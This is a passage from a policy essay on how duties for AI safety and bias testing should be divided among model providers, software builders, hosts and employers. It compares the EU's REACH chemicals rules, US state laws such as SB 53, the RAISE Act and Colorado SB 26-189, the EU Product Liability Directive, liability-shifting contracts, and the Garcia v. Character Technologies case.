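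Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why more testing by developers would not remove the difficulty. A test of a system built for one task has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and other testers can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no single task, so developers test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the scores often predict performance in a real job poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that model-level rules tend to be broad but shallow, because a model's many uses share little except the model's technical features, such as its size.

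This is a strong argument against relying on model providers to prevent unfair hiring. The argument is weaker for abilities such as writing attack code, which a provider can test without knowing what product a customer will build.

### Most duties on the firms that use the model

Engler proposed that a developer selling a model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use should have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The firm building software on the model could then test and alter it freely, and would take full responsibility for the result. Engler argued that hosted access discourages thorough testing because developers charge by the amount of data a customer sends. The proposal would also simplify supervision, since one company close to the use would have both the information and the duties.

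However, a hiring-software firm with eight staff could have every file and still not know how to look for a fault. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) points out that computing power is expensive and scarce, so a firm may be unable to run a model even after downloading it. Developers might also refuse to sell for high-risk uses if they had to give up control of their most valuable property. Engler concedes that the proposal does nothing to prevent misuse and would probably make it slightly worse by spreading more copies.

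The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on the context in which people use a model (*AI safety is not a model property*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024). A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, can look like any other work email. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

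The essay says developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of misuse, because they profit from the beneficial uses, but it identifies no legal tool for making them pay. It also accepts that models should refuse a few kinds of request, such as those for sexual images of children, and that its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Later events have strengthened this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that openly released models added little risk when people used them to find software flaws automatically. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws.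 The model had that ability regardless of what product a customer might build with it.

### Dividing the duties by criteria

Many writers want to share the duties, and a few have proposed criteria for doing so. Teichmann uses four:

- control, meaning who can change the relevant part of the system;
- foreseeability, meaning who can reasonably predict the harm;
- benefit, meaning who profits from the AI;
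- capability, meaning who has the skills, money and access to act.

Brown's framework for the Ada Lovelace Institute overlaps with these. Brown asks what information each company can provide, which company has the best incentive to deal with a risk, which can do so most effectively, and how far contracts can assign responsibility. The question about incentives is a useful addition because a company may be able to find a fault but have a commercial reason not to look for it.

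Unlike Teichmann's other criteria, benefit helps decide who should pay rather than who should do the work. A bank that saves money through automated credit scoring can fairly be asked to spend some of the savings on monitoring, but the savings do not enable it to retrain the model.

The criteria can also conflict. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over later use. Teichmann offers this as a reason to relax some of the developer's duties. But the developer could foresee that strangers would alter the model, which is a reason to require more testing before release. Teichmann does not rank the criteria, so a legislature would have to decide which one takes priority.

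The main danger of sharing duties is that each company expects another to act. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but almost always thought that dealing with them was somebody else's job. Teichmann expects a principled division of duties to prevent this. The chemicals inspections give reason to doubt that, because REACH defines its roles fairly clearly, yet few of the end-users without an exposure scenario had asked their supplier why they didn't have one.

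### Testing for dangerous knowledge and for bias

The table applies Teichmann's criteria to three duties. It leaves out the benefit criterion because every company in the chain profits in some way. The host is the company that runs the model.

| | Test for dangerous knowledge | Test for bias in hiring | Stop deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Model provider | Provider, builder and employer each control a part | Host |
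| Foreseeability | Model provider | Builder and employer | Provider for the general risk, host for a particular customer |
| Capability | Model provider, with outside experts | Builder, with employers' data | Host, and defenders outside the chain |
| Who should have the main duty | Model provider | Builder | Provider before release, host afterwards |

Testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon is a job for the model's provider. A hiring-software firm does not employ weapons specialists. If 200 such firms each ran the test, they would repeat the same work and spread hazardous test questions to 200 companies.

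Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model provider has a reason not to look very hard for the most powerful attack its model makes possible, because it may discover a danger it cannot fix. They want independent testers to lead this work. A law could give them that role and still require the provider to commission and pay for the tests.

Responsibility for bias in hiring is harder to assign. Teichmann expects employers to foresee that a tool might discriminate and to check it for bias. But most employers have too few applicants to detect it. Suppose a tool recommends 30 per cent of younger applicants and 20 per cent of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 20 applicants in each group would expect it to recommend six younger and four older people. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a difference of two or more over half the time. A software firm with 200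 such customers could compare 4,000 applicants in each group, and a result of 1,200 against 800 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

The builder should therefore have the main duty to test, and employers should have to send it their results. The builder can also run a meaningful test, because a hiring tool has a fixed task, which Wang and colleagues find that a general-purpose model lacks. If the builder traces the bias to the model, only the provider can correct it for everyone.

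### Why deliberate misuse fits the comparison badly

REACH mainly deals with exposure during ordinary work, where most painters, for example, follow similar routines and none of them wants to be harmed. An attacker follows no typical routine and will search for whatever the tests missed. A model that refuses 999 in 1,000 dangerous requests may still fail to stop someone who can rephrase a request a thousand times.

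Unlike a solvent maker, a model provider also cannot send all its test results to every customer. A more detailed solvent data sheet helps a careful painter and harms nobody, but a detailed account of which attacks a model performs well, and which wording gets past its safeguards, would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

The EU deals with the deliberate misuse of chemicals mostly through laws other than REACH, such as the one that requires sellers of explosives precursors to report suspicious purchases. A company that hosts a model can likewise watch for suspicious requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account, while the model must judge each request as it arrives. They would require every host, including hosts of openly released models, to meet standards for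 monitoring and reporting.

When someone runs published weights on their own computer, no hosting company monitors what they do. The remaining safeguards are the developer's tests before release and defences elsewhere, such as email scanners. The cost of those defences falls mostly on people other than the attacker and the developer.

### State laws in the United States

American states have tried several of these divisions. The dates and duties for the first two laws in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

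| Law | Who has the duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
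| California, rules on automated decisions | Businesses that use such systems | Notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a human | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of decision tools | Developers inform deployers; deployers inform people and offer human review | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly address catastrophes, such as a model helping to kill dozens of people. They do not cover biased hiring, and they place no duties on the hiring-software firm or the employer. This suits their purpose, since the provider is the right company to test a model for dangerous knowledge.

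Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and housing. It would also have required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). After strong opposition from industry, the state postponed it from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department intervened. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original law never took effect.

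The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is narrower but closer to REACH than the other American laws in the table. A developer must tell deployers its tool's purpose, known harmful or inappropriate uses, its limitations and how a person should review the results. It must also notify them directly of updates likely to change the tool's performance, including changes to the model's parameters. Article 53 of the AI Act does not require model providers to do this for existing customers. An employer that rejects an applicant with the tool's help must explain the tool's role within 30 days. If the applicant asks, the employer must let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, must have a person reconsider the decision.

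But the new law does not require anyone to test the tool for bias. If the developer has never looked for bias against older applicants, it has no "known limitation" to report. The old law's annual assessments would have been more likely to find such bias.

The law also gives model suppliers a reason not to learn about their customers' products. A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in such a tool, but not if another firm built the component into one without the company's "actual knowledge".

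California's rules on automated decisions apply only if the system substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They don't cover an employer whose recruiter properly reviews every ranking of applicants the system produces. In Colorado, the same employer is covered, whatever its size, if the ranking affects who gets the job.

In late November 2026 Colorado's law was still due to apply from 1 January, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The state's attorney general published revised draft rules in October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects that this promise is not binding and wants at least twelve months' notice after the final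 rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Companies may have little to fear at first, because the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

### Compensation for victims

REACH does not compensate people who are harmed, so a painter with liver damage from the solvent must claim on workplace insurance or sue. Any fine the solvent maker pays goes to the state, as do fines under the AI Act. Liability law can make a company pay for harm that the safety rules did not prevent.

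The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they do not have to prove that a company was careless.

Suppose a gardener follows the chatbot's advice on mixing pesticides, breathes in a toxic gas and spends a month in hospital. If the fault lies in the model, the gardener can sue the software firm as the maker of the product and the model provider as the maker of a defective component. Each is liable for the full amount, so the gardener can collect it from whichever company can pay. The software firm cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, but the model provider has a defence if the fault came from the chatbot's design, for example because the software firm had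 instructed the model never to refuse a request.

A court would first have to decide whether the bad advice was a defect in the software, because the Directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. An AI system that steered a garden sprayer into someone would be a clearer case of a defect.

Outsiders have difficulty proving that an AI model is defective, so the Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A builder that neglects its duties under the AI Act may therefore be more likely to lose a later lawsuit.

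But the evidence may have disappeared by the time a victim brings a claim. Victims generally have up to ten years after a product goes on sale to do so, and many hosted models are in service for much less time. According to research Brown cites, the most important means of establishing responsibility is a saved copy of the system as it was when the harm occurred. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep old documentation, but an expert could not use it to repeat the conversation that led to the gardener's injury.

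The Directive does not help a rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and lost earnings do not trigger liability by themselves. The applicant has to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer, who may know least about why the tool rejected the applicant. Teichmann expects a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

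Colorado's law deals with this situation more directly. If an applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides the fault between the tool's developer and the employer that deployed it, according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This resembles REACH's distinction between uses the supplier has covered and uses the customer must assess.

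### How contracts move the cost

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. But companies can still largely decide by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to business customers at the fees paid over the previous year. Many also require the customer to reimburse them for claims arising from the customer's product (an indemnity).

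Suppose a court awards the injured gardener €400,000 because of a fault in the model, and the software firm had paid €30,000 for access to the model that year. If the gardener collects from the software firm, the cap may limit what the firm can recover from the provider to €30,000, leaving it to bear the other €370,000 for a fault that was not its own. If the gardener collects from the provider instead, an indemnity could let the provider recover the money from the software firm. A small firm that needs access to a leading model will seldom be able to negotiate either clause out of the contract.

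These clauses protect the provider only while the software firm has money or insurance. If the firm goes bankrupt, the gardener can still claim full compensation from the provider, which will recover little through the indemnity. A provider therefore has some reason to check that its customers are competent and insured.

The Directive protects small software companies in one situation. If a small firm supplies a software component, the maker of the finished product can agree not to reclaim compensation from it, and the Directive makes that agreement binding. But in the AI supply chain, the component maker is often the large company and the maker of the finished product the small one. In those cases, the rule does not protect the small company.

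Colorado goes further for discrimination. Its law voids any clause that makes a developer or deployer bear the cost of the other's discriminatory acts. A model supplier that counts as a developer could not use its standard terms to make a software firm or employer pay for the supplier's share of the fault. The main exception is for a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended. Companies may still buy insurance. EU legislators could adopt the same rule for injuries, so that a provider responsible for a fault in its model would normally bear the cost.

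### A claim against a model supplier

American courts have long held the maker of a finished product responsible for its parts. Brown cites *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which New York's highest court held in 1916 that a car maker should have tested the components it used. The driver had been hurt when a wheel that Buick had bought from another company collapsed. Brown uses the case to show that responsibility should fall on the company best able to find and control the risk. Buick's closest counterpart in AI is the application builder. The court did not decide whether the wheel maker could also be liable, and model suppliers face the same question today.

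*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised that question for AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the company that made the app, its founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google's technology formed part of the app. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app and that the two companies were separate.

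In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the maker of a component, because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component or taken part in the design.

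The ruling shows that a model supplier cannot count on having such a claim dismissed at the start merely because another company made the app, though it does not bind other courts. It could also lead cautious suppliers to give customers less help with integrating a model, because that help might make them liable, even though customers need it to build safe products. The EU's Directive largely avoids this problem by making component makers liable for defects in the component, however much help they gave. Colorado's exemption for suppliers without "actual knowledge" does not. But a software firm there could write to its model supplier and describe the hiring tool, as a paint maker may describe its use of a solvent under REACH, and the supplier could then no longer claim that it did not know.
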